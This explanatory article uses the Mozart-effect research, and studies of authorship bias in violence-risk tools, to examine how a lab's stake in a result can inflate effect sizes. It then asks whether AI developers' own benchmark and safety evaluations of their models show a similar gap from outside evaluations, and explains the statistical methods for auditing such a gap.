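# Allegiance bias in AI developers' evaluations of their own models: the Mozart-effect comparison and how to audit for it

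## What is the Mozart effect, and what does it have to do with AI developers testing their own models?

The Mozart effect is a small, short-lived rise in scores on tests of spatial reasoning after a person listens to a Mozart piano sonata. Rauscher, Shaw and Ky (1993) first reported it in *Music and spatial task performance*, a letter to *Nature*, and other psychologists tried to reproduce it over much of the next two decades, with mixed success. Pietschnig, Voracek and Formann (2010) pooled nearly 40 of these studies in *Mozart effect-Shmozart effect* and found that the effect was noticeably larger in studies by Rauscher and her colleagues than in studies by other researchers.

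Companies that build AI models are in something like the position of Rauscher's laboratory. They test their own models, publish the scores, and stand to gain or lose a lot of money depending on the results. Would someone with nothing at stake get the same score if they gave the same model the same test? If not, would that mean the company's result was biased?

### The 1993 experiment

Thirty-six college students each spent ten minutes listening to Mozart's Sonata for Two Pianos in D major, K. 448 (the letter prints "K488", apparently a slip), ten minutes listening to a tape of relaxation instructions, and ten minutes in silence. After each condition, they took one of three spatial tasks from the Stanford-Binet, a standard intelligence test: pattern analysis, multiple-choice matrices, or paper folding and cutting. In the paper task, students see a sheet being folded and cut, then pick the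 drawing that shows how it will look unfolded.

The students averaged 57.56 after Mozart, 54.61 after the relaxation tape and 54.00 after silence, on a scale with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 8. Rauscher and colleagues converted these averages into IQ equivalents of 119, 111 and 110, the source of the famous "eight or nine IQ points". The gain did not outlast the 10 to 15 minutes each student spent on the task.

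The short letter omits some details. Schellenberg (2012) notes in *Cognitive Performance After Listening to Music*, a review of the field, that readers have to assume the experimenters rotated the order of the conditions and of the tasks. There are six possible orders of each, so a full rotation would put exactly one student in each of 36 combinations. The letter reports no order effects, but its main statistical result does not match the analysis it describes. Because no student took the same task twice, comparing Mozart with silence makes sense only if the three tasks measure the same ability. Rauscher and colleagues said in 1993 that they do, a claim that later became important.

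### Publicity and replication

Newspapers reported the finding at once and kept citing it. Bangerter and Heath, in *The Mozart effect*, searched the 50 largest American newspapers and found that over eight years these newspapers cited the letter about 11 times as often as other *Nature* reports from the same weeks. The story also changed as it spread. In 1994 some 80% of the articles mentioned college students, the only people in the experiment; after 2000 about 30% did. No articles mentioned babies in 1995, but 55% did in 1999, although nobody had tested the effect on babies. In 1998 Georgia set out to give new mothers free classical CDs, and Florida told state-funded day-care centres to play classical music every day.

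Rauscher had not claimed this. "It's a small gain and it doesn't last very long," she says in KPBS's *'Mozart Effect' Was Just What We Wanted To Hear* (2010). But her group did have a stake in the result. Its theory was that complex music primes the same brain firing patterns involved in spatial reasoning, and according to Steele, a persistent critic, the researchers used that theory to argue for more music in schools.

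Other laboratories tried the experiment, and only some found the effect. The first reviewers to combine the results also disagreed. Chabris (1999), in *Prelude or requiem for the 'Mozart effect'?*, concluded that any enhancement was small and came from a single type of task. A year later, as Schellenberg recounts, another reviewer found the effect robust for tasks that resemble paper folding. Schellenberg's own experiments suggested that the effect depended little on Mozart's music. Schubert worked just as well, and so did a Stephen King story for students who preferred it to the sonata. On this account, people do slightly better on some tests when something has made them alert and put them in a good mood. Rauscher herself later said that the listener has to enjoy the music.

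### Putting numbers on a disagreement

"Some found it and some didn't" is a poor summary of a literature, because it hides how large the effects were. An effect size is a number for how large a difference is. The usual one in this field is Cohen's d, the difference between two group means divided by their standard deviation:

d = (mean of group 1 − mean of group 2) / standard deviation

In *The Mystery of the Mozart Effect*, Steele, Bass and Crook (1999) tried to repeat a second, more fully described study that Rauscher's group had published in 1995, following the group's published advice on how to produce the effect. Their Mozart listeners solved an average of 11.77 of 16 paper-folding items, and their silent group solved 11.60. Scores within each group had a standard deviation of about 3 items, so the 0.17-item difference gives an effect size, d, of 0.17 / 3, or about 0.06. The 1995 study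 had a d of 0.72 for the same comparison. If scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.72 puts the average Mozart listener ahead of about 76% of the silent group. A d of 0.06 puts that listener ahead of about 52%, barely more than the 50% expected if there were no difference.

A meta-analysis combines the effect sizes of many studies into one estimate, giving more weight to the more precise studies, which are mostly the larger ones. The 1995 study had 79 participants and the 1999 one had 125. Weighting the two results by number of participants gives (79 × 0.72 + 125 × 0.06) / 204, or about 0.32. Real meta-analyses use a more careful weight, based on each study's margin of error. Pietschnig and colleagues' meta-analysis of the whole literature found d = 0.37 for Mozart against silence or some other non-musical condition, and 0.38 for other music against the same kind of condition.

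An average can hide differences between groups of studies, though. Suppose ten studies average d = 0.30, but the five that tested students one at a time average 0.50 and the five that tested them in groups average 0.10. The testing format is then a moderator, a feature of studies that goes with larger or smaller effects. Schellenberg does blame most failed replications of the Mozart effect on group testing, since a roomful of students told to sit together in silence makes an odd comparison condition. But Steele and colleagues repeated their experiment with one student per session and still found no effect. A moderator is only a correlation across studies. Nobody assigns laboratories at random to test people alone or in groups, and laboratories that differ in one habit tend to differ in others, so the testing format may not be what causes the difference. The same caution applies when the moderator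 is which laboratory did the work.

Publication bias is the distortion that arises when studies with striking results are more likely to be published. If the true effect is d = 0.2, five equally large studies might find −0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, which average 0.2. If journals publish only the last two, the published average is 0.4, twice the true effect, even though no individual study went wrong. Pietschnig and colleagues found signs of publication bias in research on the Mozart effect and concluded that their estimates should be lower.

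### Allegiance

When an effect is larger in its originators' own studies, their stake in it may have influenced the results. Psychotherapy researchers use the term "researcher allegiance" for an investigator's belief that one of the treatments in a trial is better. According to *Allegiance effects in cognitive processing therapy (CPT) for posttraumatic stress disorder (PTSD)*, allegiance bias arises when that belief accounts for some or all of the treatment's apparent effect, a problem Luborsky first raised in 1975. The idea applies to other fields if we define allegiance bias slightly more broadly, as distortion of a result, deliberate or not, that comes from the investigator's stake in what is being tested.

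Allegiance bias can be unintentional. Luborsky already had inadvertent distortion in mind, and Leichsenring, Abbass and colleagues (2016) write that allegiances often work unconsciously, through design decisions such as which outcome to measure.

The Mozart literature has a possible example of allegiance bias. In 1993 the original group treated its three spatial tasks as equal measures of one ability. By 1998, after several failed replications elsewhere, Rauscher and Shaw held that only paper folding and cutting showed the effect, and that others had failed because they used the wrong task. Schellenberg points out that the 1993 data could not have supported this claim, because the design could not separate the effect of the music from the effect of the task. Rauscher and Shaw may have been entirely sincere, but researchers with no theory to protect might have been slower to limit the effect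 to that one task.

### How developers test AI models

Engineers test what a model can do by running it on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. A benchmark might have 500 programming problems, and a model that solves 350 of them scores 70%. Software called a harness presents each problem, runs any tools the model may use and scores the answers. Somebody also has to decide how to word the instructions, which tools to provide, how much computing to allow for each problem and whether to tune the model for the task. These decisions make up the elicitation, the effort to bring out what the model can do.

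Elicitation can change a score considerably. Suppose the same model solves 310 of the 500 problems (62%) with a bare prompt and a single attempt, and 350 (70%) when it can run its code and fix the errors. Both figures are correct, but they measure slightly different things, and a reader who sees only "70%" in a table can't tell which was measured.

Because benchmark results are proportions, an odds ratio is often more convenient than Cohen's d for comparing them. It is the odds of success in one group divided by the odds in another, so a ratio of 1 means no difference. At 70% the odds are 70 to 30, or 2.33, and at 62% they are 1.63, which gives an odds ratio of 1.43. The measure is useful near the top of the scale, where a few points mean more. Going from 89% to 97% is also a rise of eight points, but the odds ratio is about 4, because failures fall from 11 problems in a hundred to 3.

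Developers test for safety in much the same way. For example, they count how often a model goes along with harmful requests or deceives its user in a staged scenario. When they release a model, they usually publish a system card, a document that reports such results alongside the capability scores. Testing by the developer is called first-party evaluation, and testing by an independent body, such as a university group or a government institute, is called third-party evaluation.

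Much of the public evidence on a new model comes from the company that developed it, which has had the model for months before anyone else can try it, can pay for the computing, and decides what goes into the system card. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, requested by the state's governor, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) list pre-deployment testing among the areas where the public lacks information, and recommend legal protection for third-party evaluators. They add that AI evaluation is not yet a rigorous science. That leaves many choices about harness and elicitation to whoever runs the test.

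### A gap and a bias

Do developers' results show a lab effect like the one in research on the Mozart effect? This question has two parts, and it is easy to mistake an answer to the first for an answer to both.

Suppose a developer reports a score of 70% for its model on those 500 problems, and a university group reports 62% for the same model. The eight-point difference is a developer-independent gap, which is the difference between a developer's result for its own model and an outsider's result for that model, whatever the cause. Allegiance bias may have caused the gap, but there are other possible explanations. The developer's engineers may be better at prompting a model they built, or they may have spent more on computing. The university group may have used an older version of the model or made a mistake in its test harness.

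In psychology, Lilienfeld (2008) warned that "allegiance effect" may be a misnomer, since it implies a bias before anyone has established the cause. Psychotherapy researchers could plausibly favour certain therapies because those therapies work better. Munder, Flückiger and colleagues (2012) tested this idea in *Is the allegiance effect an epiphenomenon of true efficacy differences between treatments?* The equivalent explanation is easier to rule out for AI models. If two parties test the same version of a model on the same problems, the model's true quality is the same for both and cannot explain why their scores differ.

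Rauscher's own defence was that differences in skill can explain failed replications. In *Discussion of Research*, a 1999 draft reply to her critics, she complained that they had included irrelevant tasks and departed from the original designs. Some people's failure to get bread to rise, she wrote, does not disprove a "yeast effect". She counted at least 12 replications, seven of them from independent laboratories. Experiments do take skill, so her argument is fair up to a point, but it can excuse any failure, and Steele, Bass and Crook had followed her group's procedure fairly closely when they got their result of 0.06. An AI developer can likewise answer any disappointing outside score by saying, sometimes correctly, that the tester did not know how to get the best out of the model.

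The direction of the gap between developers' and outsiders' scores can help show whether skill or the developers' stake in the result explains it. A developer benefits from a high score on a programming benchmark, but usually from a low score on a test of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, because a low score makes the model look safe to release. Skilled elicitation raises scores on both kinds of test. If skill explains the gaps, developers should report higher scores than outsiders on both. If their stake explains the gaps, they should report higher scores on programming benchmarks and lower scores on weapons tests.

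## How much larger were the effects from the Rauscher and Rideout labs, and why?

People usually say the effects from these labs were about three times as large as those from other labs. The evidence for a gap is fairly good, but the evidence for that number is thin. In the abstract of their meta-analysis, Pietschnig and colleagues call the gap their central finding, but they describe the effect in studies by Rauscher and her colleagues only as "noticeably higher" than in other studies. The phrase "more than three times" comes from secondary summaries, which apply it to published studies from the labs of Rauscher or B. E. Rideout, another psychologist who studied the effect. Those summaries don't include an average for each group or a margin of error.

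### The 2010 estimates

The meta-analysis covered more than 3,000 participants and included unpublished work. Some of that work was academic theses, according to *Definitive review of the Mozart effect*, a summary on Memory Key, a website about memory. The table gives each of the three main results with its 95% confidence interval, the range of true values that fit the data reasonably well.

| Comparison | Effect size (d) | 95% confidence interval |
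|---|---|---|
| Mozart's sonata against silence or something non-musical | 0.37 | 0.23 to 0.52 |
| Other music against silence or something non-musical | 0.38 | 0.13 to 0.63 |
| Mozart's sonata against other music | 0.15 | 0.02 to 0.28 |

The comparison with other music matters most for any claim about Mozart specifically. A d of 0.15 would put the average Mozart listener ahead of about 56% of people who had heard other music, and the interval only just excludes zero. Mozart can have this small advantage even though Mozart and other music did equally well against silence, because the three comparisons draw on different sets of studies. Memory Key suggests that the advantage reflects the mixture of music Mozart was compared with, some of which was probably less arousing.

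### Measuring the gap between labs

The data behind the first row of the table are public. The *mozart* dataset in metaviz, a free package for the statistics language R, lists the sample size, effect size and standard error (the typical size of the chance error in a result) for each of 38 studies. It also records whether each study was unpublished and whether it came from the lab of Rauscher or Rideout.

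A common mistake in comparing two groups of studies is to test each group separately. If the effect is statistically significant in one group and not in the other, the groups may still have the same true effect, because one of them may simply be too small to give a clear answer. The right test looks at the difference itself:

z = (d₁ − d₂) / √(SE₁² + SE₂²)

By convention, a z above 1.96 or below −1.96 counts as statistically significant. The formula works for two single studies as well as for two averages. For example, the effect was d = 0.72 in Rauscher's 1995 study of 79 students and d = 0.06 in the repetition by Steele, Bass and Crook with 125 students. If both teams split their students evenly among three conditions, the standard errors are about 0.28 and 0.22. The difference of 0.66 then has a standard error of 0.36, and z is about 1.8. This is just short of the usual threshold, so chance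 could account for even a difference this large, which is a good reason to pool many studies before drawing conclusions about labs.

A ratio is harder to estimate precisely than a difference. Suppose the studies from the two labs average 0.90 (standard error 0.20) and all the others average 0.30 (standard error 0.08). These numbers are invented, though the second standard error is close to the one that the 2010 interval implies for the whole literature. They give clear evidence of a difference (z = 2.8), but the 95% interval for the ratio runs from about 1.5 to 5.9. Without the interval from the real data, "about three" could therefore mean a modest gap or a very large one.

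Meta-analysts usually run this test as a meta-regression, which predicts each study's effect size from its features:

dᵢ = b₀ + b₁ × labᵢ + uᵢ + eᵢ

Here labᵢ is 1 if study i came from the Rauscher or Rideout labs and 0 if it did not. The average effect in everyone else's studies is b₀, and b₁ is the gap. The last two terms stand for real variation among studies and for chance error. The manual for metafor, another R package, uses the same method on 48 studies of school writing exercises to ask whether the effect depends on pupils' grade level. For the Mozart data, one line is enough:

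`rma(yi = d, sei = se, mods = ~ rr_lab, data = mozart)`

This simple version treats every study as independent, but studies from one lab share staff, rooms and a pool of students. The studies labeled "yes" come from only two labs, so the uncertainty about b₁ is larger than the printed value.

The factor of three allows a rough estimate of the average effect in other labs, which we can call x. Suppose the two labs supply a fifth of the weight in the meta-analysis, where the overall average is 0.37. Then 0.2 × 3x + 0.8 × x = 0.37, which gives 0.26 for the other labs and 0.79 for the two. The other labs' average would be 0.31 if the two labs supplied a tenth of the weight, and 0.22 if they supplied a third. These figures are approximate because the quoted factor covers only published studies. They suggest that dropping both labs would shrink the average effect without removing it, though publication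 bias might account for much of what remains.

### Why does Rideout count as an original lab?

Rideout did not co-write the 1993 letter. He published three papers on the effect with various co-authors between 1996 and 1998, all in *Perceptual and Motor Skills*. In *Do Rats Show a Mozart Effect?* (2003), Steele counted one of these papers among only two successes by other laboratories, against a dozen failures. Steele, a leading critic, therefore treated Rideout's work as independent confirmation, while the 2010 dataset groups it with Rauscher's. The 2010 paper's abstract mentions only Rauscher and colleagues.

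The grouping may be justified, since someone who publishes three papers on an effect in three years probably has some attachment to it. But Schellenberg also replicated the basic effect and published a series of papers about it, and he was in neither lab. A rule that includes Rideout and leaves out Schellenberg would have to depend on what each believed about the effect, and someone would have to apply it to every author without looking at the results.

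If the meta-analysts saw the results before choosing which labs to single out, that choice could have created part of the gap. Suppose ten labs all study a true effect of 0.30, each with a standard error of 0.20. On average, the two labs with the largest results will find an effect of about 0.55, and the other eight about 0.24. Comparing the two groups would then show an effect more than twice as large in the top two labs, purely by chance.

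Neither the abstract nor the dataset's manual mentions fixing the groups in advance. The Vienna team also had a point of view. The University of Vienna's announcement of the study, *Mozart's music does not make you smarter*, presents the meta-analysis as exposing a legend. None of this shows that anyone chose the groups to suit a conclusion, but researchers who study allegiance may have allegiances of their own, which could affect the choices they make in a meta-analysis.

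Singling out Rauscher's lab is easier to defend than singling out Rideout's, because Hetland had found the gap ten years earlier. Her 2000 paper, *Listening to music enhances spatial-temporal reasoning*, pooled 36 experiments with 2,465 people and concluded that the effect was real. Steele reports that Hetland also found, in the same data, that the average effect from Rauscher's lab was more than twice as large as in other labs, a statistically significant difference. Hetland was sympathetic to the Mozart effect and had no obvious reason to look for this difference. Her result isn't a fully separate confirmation, since the 2010 meta-analysis covers much of the same literature, but the suspicion about Rauscher's lab did predate that analysis.

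### Missing studies and small samples

Selective publication is the most familiar reason for an inflated average. Psychologists in Liège have twice tried to estimate how much it matters here. Their first analysis, which is undated but cites a 2020 paper, applied three correction methods to the 2010 effect sizes. The corrected averages were 0.23, 0.28 and 0.40, so one method slightly raised the estimate. All three intervals excluded zero, though the lowest barely did.

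The second analysis, which is preliminary and cites work from 2024, covered 37 studies selected from a new search. The average effect was a Hedges' g of 0.236 (interval 0.111 to 0.36). Hedges' g is Cohen's d with a small adjustment for sample size. Trim and fill, a correction that adds imaginary studies until the scatter of small-study results looks symmetrical, reduced the estimate to 0.099 (interval −0.061 to 0.259). Two other models, designed for studies that report several related results, gave 0.231 and 0.167. The true average is therefore probably smaller than the 2010 figure of 0.37, and the trim-and-fill estimate is compatible with no effect.

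These corrections can treat a difference between labs as publication bias. Trim and fill assumes that if small studies show unusually large effects, the unfavourable small studies are missing. If Rauscher's lab ran small studies and got large effects for some other reason, the scatter would be lopsided even if everybody had published everything, and the method would wrongly correct for missing studies. Signs of publication bias and a gap between labs may be partly the same pattern in the data, and neither Liège analysis separates the labs.

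Small samples make selective publication much more damaging. The median study in the first Liège analysis had 41 participants. Statistical power is the chance that a study will detect an effect that really exists, and researchers usually aim for 80%. The median power in this literature was between 18% and 43%, depending on which corrected average is right. The Liège psychologists also calculated that 51% to 71% of significant findings would be false if only one in ten of the hypotheses tested were true, and 10% to 21% if half were true.

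Small samples can also easily produce a threefold difference if a lab reports its results selectively. With 41 people in two equal groups, a difference must reach a d of about 0.63 to be statistically significant. If the true effect is 0.20, every significant result will exaggerate it at least threefold, and the average significant result in the expected direction will be about 0.76. A lab that wrote up only those results would report an average effect nearly four times as large as a lab that wrote up everything.

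Selective reporting would explain the gap only if Rauscher and Rideout had been more selective than other researchers, and the evidence on that is mixed. Hetland looked for unpublished studies to avoid publication bias, and ten of her 26 studies were unpublished, including several from Rauscher's lab. Steele thinks this helps explain why she found an average effect of 0.50 for spatial tasks when Chabris, who used published studies, found a much smaller one. If unpublished work from Rauscher's lab raised the average, journals' preference for striking results can't be the full explanation, though a lab can still choose which of its unpublished results to give a reviewer.

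### Choices in the analysis

Researchers can also inflate an effect by trying several analyses and reporting the one that works. The 1993 experiment had three spatial tasks and two comparison conditions, so someone looking for an effect of Mozart could make six comparisons. If the music did nothing and the six were independent, the chance of at least one reaching the usual 5% threshold would be 26%. Because people who do well on one spatial task tend to do well on others, the real chance would be lower, but still above 5%.

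There is no direct evidence that Rauscher's group searched for favourable analyses in this way, but there is evidence of careless statistics. Besides the error in the 1993 letter, Schellenberg found a worse one in the 1998 paper in which Rauscher and Shaw re-examined the original data and limited the effect to paper folding. They reported an analysis that requires nine scores from each student, one for every pairing of the three tasks with the three listening conditions, but each student had only three scores. Their figures did not match any legitimate analysis of the data.

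Schellenberg allows that Rauscher and Shaw may have described the averages correctly. A mistake in a statistical test can push the result in either direction, so this one isn't proof of bias. It is more worrying because the faulty analysis supported Rauscher and Shaw's answer to the failed replications.

The 1995 study is a milder example. The students took tests on five consecutive days. The Mozart group did better than the others on the spatial task on the second day, the first with music, but the groups no longer differed on the third and fourth days. A memory test on the fifth day showed no benefit, which Rauscher's group used to argue for a special link between Mozart and spatial ability. Schellenberg thinks spatial scores had levelled off with practice, and that after five days of tests the students may have been too bored for music to help. His explanations are reasonable. But if a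 negative result also counts as evidence for a more specific version of the theory, the theory is hard to disprove.

### Expectations

Students' own expectations could raise their scores, particularly after newspapers had publicized the Mozart effect. *Is listening to Mozart the only way to enhance spatial reasoning?* tested this directly. The researchers predicted that expectations would help and found that they did not. Spatial scores rose after several activities, including ones without Mozart. Schellenberg's review cites other research in which it did matter whether participants knew the hypothesis, so the question remains open. Publicity reached students everywhere, so it could produce a gap between labs only if some labs' students knew more about the hypothesis than others did.

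Experimenters' expectations are a more likely source of a gap, since experimenters differ from lab to lab. Steele's paper on rats describes how expectations might affect results without any dishonesty. In 1998 Rauscher and two colleagues reported that rats learned a maze faster if they had heard the Mozart sonata for 12 hours a day, from before birth until they were two months old, than if they had heard music by Philip Glass or white noise. Rauscher and Shaw cited the result as proof that the effect did not depend on culture or mood.

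Steele pointed out that rats are deaf for about the first 11 days of life. He compared the score of the sonata's first movement with measurements of rats' hearing and estimated that even the adult rats could not have heard 1,913 of the movement's 2,790 notes at the volume used. He suspected that the effect came from how the researchers had formed their groups. They put each litter entirely in one condition, so the groups could differ by heredity. They then removed surplus pups to make the groups equal in size, when they already knew which music each litter had heard. An experimenter who unconsciously kept the livelier pups in the Mozart group would make that group faster.

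Steele offers this as a plausible guess and adds that the details needed to check it may not have been recorded. Rauscher and Hinton (2006), in *The Mozart Effect: Music Listening Is Not Music Instruction*, reply that Steele got the hearing thresholds and the note count wrong, and that other researchers have since found better maze learning after exposure to the sonata. The case shows one way a researcher's stake in a result could change it, but it can't show that the same thing happened in the experiments with students.

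### Differences in procedure

In 2006 Rauscher was still arguing that other researchers had not done the same experiment. She and Hinton wrote that most of the studies in Chabris's meta-analysis used inappropriate tasks or music and a mixture of methods. They preferred Hetland's meta-analysis, which found a larger effect for tasks that involve mentally rotating an object without a physical model to look at.

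Differences in tasks may explain some of the gap between labs. Hetland found a small average effect across all spatial tasks and a medium one when she counted only tasks of the paper-folding kind. If Rauscher's lab mostly used those tasks and others did not, it would get larger effects even without bias. But Steele, Bass and Crook used paper folding and found almost nothing, and the gap between labs first appeared in Hetland's own meta-analysis. She suggested that unidentified differences in procedure might explain it. Steele replied that nobody could check this while the relevant studies from Rauscher's lab remained unpublished.

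Rauscher also objected that Steele and his colleagues had assigned students to conditions at random. For the 1995 study, her team had used a pretest to form groups of equal ability. Matching makes an experiment more precise because it removes some of the variation between groups, but random assignment gives the same answer on average. The lack of matching might explain why one replication missed a real effect, but not why many replications would find smaller effects on average.

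Rauscher also worried that one test may leave the brain primed for the next, according to a Chinese meta-analysis by Chen, Huang and colleagues, *听古典音乐真的会变聪明吗？* ("Does listening to classical music really make you smarter?", 2023). If so, testing the same person both with and without music would hide part of the effect. Their results fit this. Across 91 studies of classical music and many kinds of mental task, the average effect was 0.48 when different people took part in each condition and 0.22 when the same people took part in all of them. The argument is awkward for Rauscher, however, because her 1993 experiment tested every student in all three conditions.

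The comparison condition could matter even more. According to Steele, Chabris found an average effect of only 0.14 for music against silence, but 0.56 for music against a relaxation tape. This fourfold difference is larger than the quoted gap between labs. Rauscher's original experiment used both comparisons. A lab that favoured relaxation tapes would report larger effects than one that favoured silence, even if both reported accurately. The pattern is not consistent across meta-analyses, though. According to Chen and colleagues, the 2010 meta-analysis estimated the effect of Mozart against silence alone at 0.48, higher than its 0.37 for silence and other non-musical conditions together.

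Schellenberg's own work casts some doubt on his view that replications failed because researchers "did not try hard enough" and tested students in groups. With the BBC, he and Susan Hallam tested more than 8,000 children aged 10 and 11 in about 200 schools. The children listened to the radio with their classmates and heard Mozart, pop songs or a discussion of the experiment. They did better on one of two spatial tasks after the pop songs, so group testing does not always eliminate an effect of music. Schellenberg also suggests that the students in Rauscher's 1995 study got to know others in their group over the five days. If Rauscher's lab tested students in groups and still found a d of 0.72, group testing does not explain well why its results were larger than everyone else's.

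### Arousal and mood

Schellenberg thinks the successful experiments found a real effect, which occurs because music changes people's arousal (how alert they are) and mood. He and his colleagues have tested this explanation in several ways. In a 2001 study, students did the paper-folding task after sitting in silence and, on another day, after listening to music. Half of them heard the Mozart sonata, which is fast and in a major key, and the rest heard Albinoni's Adagio, which is slow and sad. Mozart raised arousal, mood and scores, and Albinoni raised none of them. When the researchers adjusted statistically for changes in arousal or mood, the Mozart effect disappeared.

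Because people may have sad memories of the Adagio, the next experiment used only the Mozart sonata, in four computer-made versions that were fast or slow and in a major or minor key. Students scored higher after the fast versions than the slow ones, and after the major versions than the minor ones. Tempo changed arousal, key changed mood, and differences in arousal and mood accounted for most of the differences in scores.

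The account also predicts that the best music will depend on the listener and that the benefit will not be limited to spatial tasks. The pop songs in the BBC study fit the first prediction. A 2007 experiment fits the second. Mozart improved scores on a processing-speed test in the session where it had improved both arousal and mood, although it did not improve working memory. In the same paper, adults who didn't know which music went with which drawing rated Japanese five-year-olds' drawings as more creative after the children heard or sang familiar children's songs than after they heard classical music.

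By 2006 Rauscher and Hinton acknowledged that several studies supported this explanation. It is the best available account of why music sometimes raises scores. But any lab that plays lively music to students should get the same benefit, so it can explain the larger effects in the two labs only if the labs differed in something that affects arousal, such as how dull the comparison condition was or how enthusiastically the experimenter introduced the music.

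Schellenberg also has a theory to defend. Most of the experiments he describes at length as supporting the arousal and mood explanation are his own. He also writes that failures to replicate have no bearing on his hypothesis, because it was designed to explain successes. That makes the hypothesis hard to refute, and he and others criticise Rauscher's position for the same fault.

Chen and colleagues took only studies that had found a Mozart effect and sorted them by the theory each one supported. Fifteen effect sizes from studies supporting Rauscher's theory, that music directly primes the brain for spatial reasoning, averaged 1.29. Fourteen from studies supporting arousal and mood as the explanation averaged 0.34. Chen and colleagues conclude that the evidence favours direct priming. But leaving out studies that found no effect inflates both averages, and the size of an effect is weak evidence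 about its mechanism. The averages would look much the same if researchers tended to get larger effects because they believed in direct priming. Allegiance is only one possible explanation, since some studies were in the priming group because they had measured changes in the brain, and those may have used different methods.

### Telling the explanations apart

Each explanation predicts something different about when the gap between labs should shrink.

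| Explanation | How to check it | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing studies | Compare the labs separately for published and unpublished work | The gap is much smaller in unpublished work |
| Small samples combined with selective reporting | Compare studies of similar size | The gap is concentrated in the smallest studies |
| Choices in the analysis | Reanalyse everyone's raw data with one method fixed in advance | The gap shrinks under the common method |
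| Experimenters' expectations | Hide from experimenters which condition each student is in | Effects fall in the two labs and stay the same elsewhere |
| Differences in procedure | Have outsiders follow the two labs' instructions exactly | Outsiders get the larger effect too |

The public dataset records sample sizes and marks unpublished studies, so anyone can start on the first two checks. They could also easily give Rauscher and Rideout separate labels to see whether both labs stand out. To check procedure, someone would need to record each study's task, comparison condition and testing format from the original papers. Adding these to the meta-regression would show how much of b₁ they account for, though the estimate might well be imprecise, since there are only 38 studies and only two labs in the favoured group.

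Checking the analyses requires the original data, which may no longer be available. In *Unfounded authority, underpowered studies, and non‑transparent reporting perpetuate the Mozart effect myth*, Oberleiter and Pietschnig examined claims that the same sonata helps people with epilepsy, but they could use only eight studies with 207 patients. They had to leave out other studies because the published reports lacked details and their authors did not respond to requests for data.

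The most convincing evidence would come from a new experiment run jointly by supporters and sceptics. They would agree beforehand on the task, the music, the comparison condition and the analysis. Each team would then test its own students, with a computer playing the music and scoring the answers. If the supporters still found a larger effect, differences in the planned procedure, selective publication and flexible analysis could not be the reason. The teams could then swap students or experimenters to find out which made the difference. If the gap disappeared, expectations would be only one possible explanation, because the shared rules would have removed several possible causes at once. The teams would have to relax the rules one at a time to learn which ones mattered.

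## How large is the allegiance effect in other fields?

In other fields, people with a stake in a result usually report somewhat larger effects than people without one. The gap ranges from nothing to about a fourfold difference in the odds, and it often depends on how reviewers measure it.

### Tools for predicting violence

Courts, prisons and psychiatric hospitals use standard checklists to judge how likely someone is to commit a violent crime. The designers of a checklist often test it themselves, and good results help them sell manuals and training and find work as expert witnesses. Their position is therefore closer to an AI developer's than Rauscher's was. In *Authorship Bias in Violence Risk Assessment*, Singh, Grann and Fazel (2013) compared studies co-written by a checklist's designer with independent ones, using 104 samples that covered 30,165 people and nine common checklists.

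They measured accuracy with the diagnostic odds ratio, which is the odds that a tool flags someone who later offends, divided by the odds that it flags someone who doesn't. If a tool flags 60 of 100 future offenders and 20 of 100 other people, the ratio is (60/40) / (20/80), or 6. If it flags 33 of the other people instead of 20, the ratio falls to about 3.

The real averages were close to these examples. Designers' studies had an average ratio of 6.22 (95% confidence interval 4.68 to 8.26), and independent studies had one of 3.08 (2.45 to 3.88). A meta-regression found the difference statistically significant (p = 0.02, so chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 2% of the time). But only 12 samples came from designers' studies, against 92 from independent ones. Given the regression's margin of error, the designers' ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.1 to 4.6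 times the independent one.

The result also depends on choices the reviewers had to make. Most of the tools sort people into low, moderate and high risk, and in the main analysis Singh and colleagues counted moderate risk as a warning. When they counted only high risk, the gap was no longer significant (p = 0.31). It was also not significant when they grouped a tool's translators with its designers (4.45 against 3.04, p = 0.13), although translators often have a semi-official claim to the tool in their own country. Adjusting for the type of offence and for the sample's ethnic mix and average age did not shrink the estimated gap, but it made the estimate less certain (p = 0.08).

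Singh and colleagues suggest that designers may get better results because they follow the tool's instructions more strictly, leave poor results unpublished, or test the tool on the kinds of people and offences it was made for. The last explanation has some support, since nine of the designers' 12 samples covered only violent offending, compared with 39 of the other 92. The training of the people who applied the tools did not account for the gap, but most studies did not report it.

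None of the 25 studies by a designer or translator disclosed the conflict of interest, although six of the 16 journals involved asked authors to declare such conflicts. Some authors may have disclosed a conflict that the journal did not publish.

Tool designers have disputed the effect. As Singh and colleagues recount, Blair and colleagues found in 2008 that three of these tools predicted offending better in studies by their designers (a correlation of 0.37) than in independent studies (0.28). Harris, Rice and Quinsey, who co-designed two of the three, reanalysed the research on their own tools. After adding unpublished studies and removing overlapping samples, they found similar accuracy in designers' and independent studies. A master's thesis supervised by designers of other tools also found no effect.

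Singh and colleagues object that Harris, Rice and Quinsey ran no statistical test of the difference and covered very few tools. The thesis relied on overlapping confidence intervals, which do not rule out a significant difference. These criticisms are fair, but adding unpublished studies and removing duplicates did improve on Blair's review. The best reply to the designers is that Singh and colleagues made both improvements too and still found a gap in their main analysis.

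### Why "twice as large" depends on the scale

The reanalysis by tool designers also used a different measure, the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen offender gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen non-offender. The same gap can look large or small depending on the measure.

An odds ratio describes yes-or-no outcomes, while Cohen's d describes scores on a continuous scale. To convert one into the other, statisticians imagine a continuous score behind the yes-or-no outcome. They assume that the score follows a logistic distribution in both groups, which is a bell-shaped curve with slightly heavier tails than the normal curve, and that the spread is the same in both. The log of the odds of scoring above a cut-off c is then (m − c) / s, where m is the group's mean and s sets the width of the curve. Subtracting one group's log odds from the other's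 removes the cut-off:

ln(odds ratio) = (m₁ − m₂) / s

The standard deviation of a logistic curve is s × π/√3. Dividing the difference in means by this standard deviation gives d:

d = ln(odds ratio) × √3/π = ln(odds ratio) × 0.551

For the designers' studies, ln(6.22) is 1.83, so d is about 1.01. For the independent studies, ln(3.08) is 1.12, so d is about 0.62. The AUC figures in the table come from these values of d and assume that scores are normally distributed.

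| Measure | Designers' studies | Independent studies | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic odds ratio | 6.22 | 3.08 | 2.0 |
| Cohen's d | 1.01 | 0.62 | 1.6 |
| AUC | 0.76 | 0.67 | 1.1 |

Someone who looked only at the AUC might well call the two groups similar.

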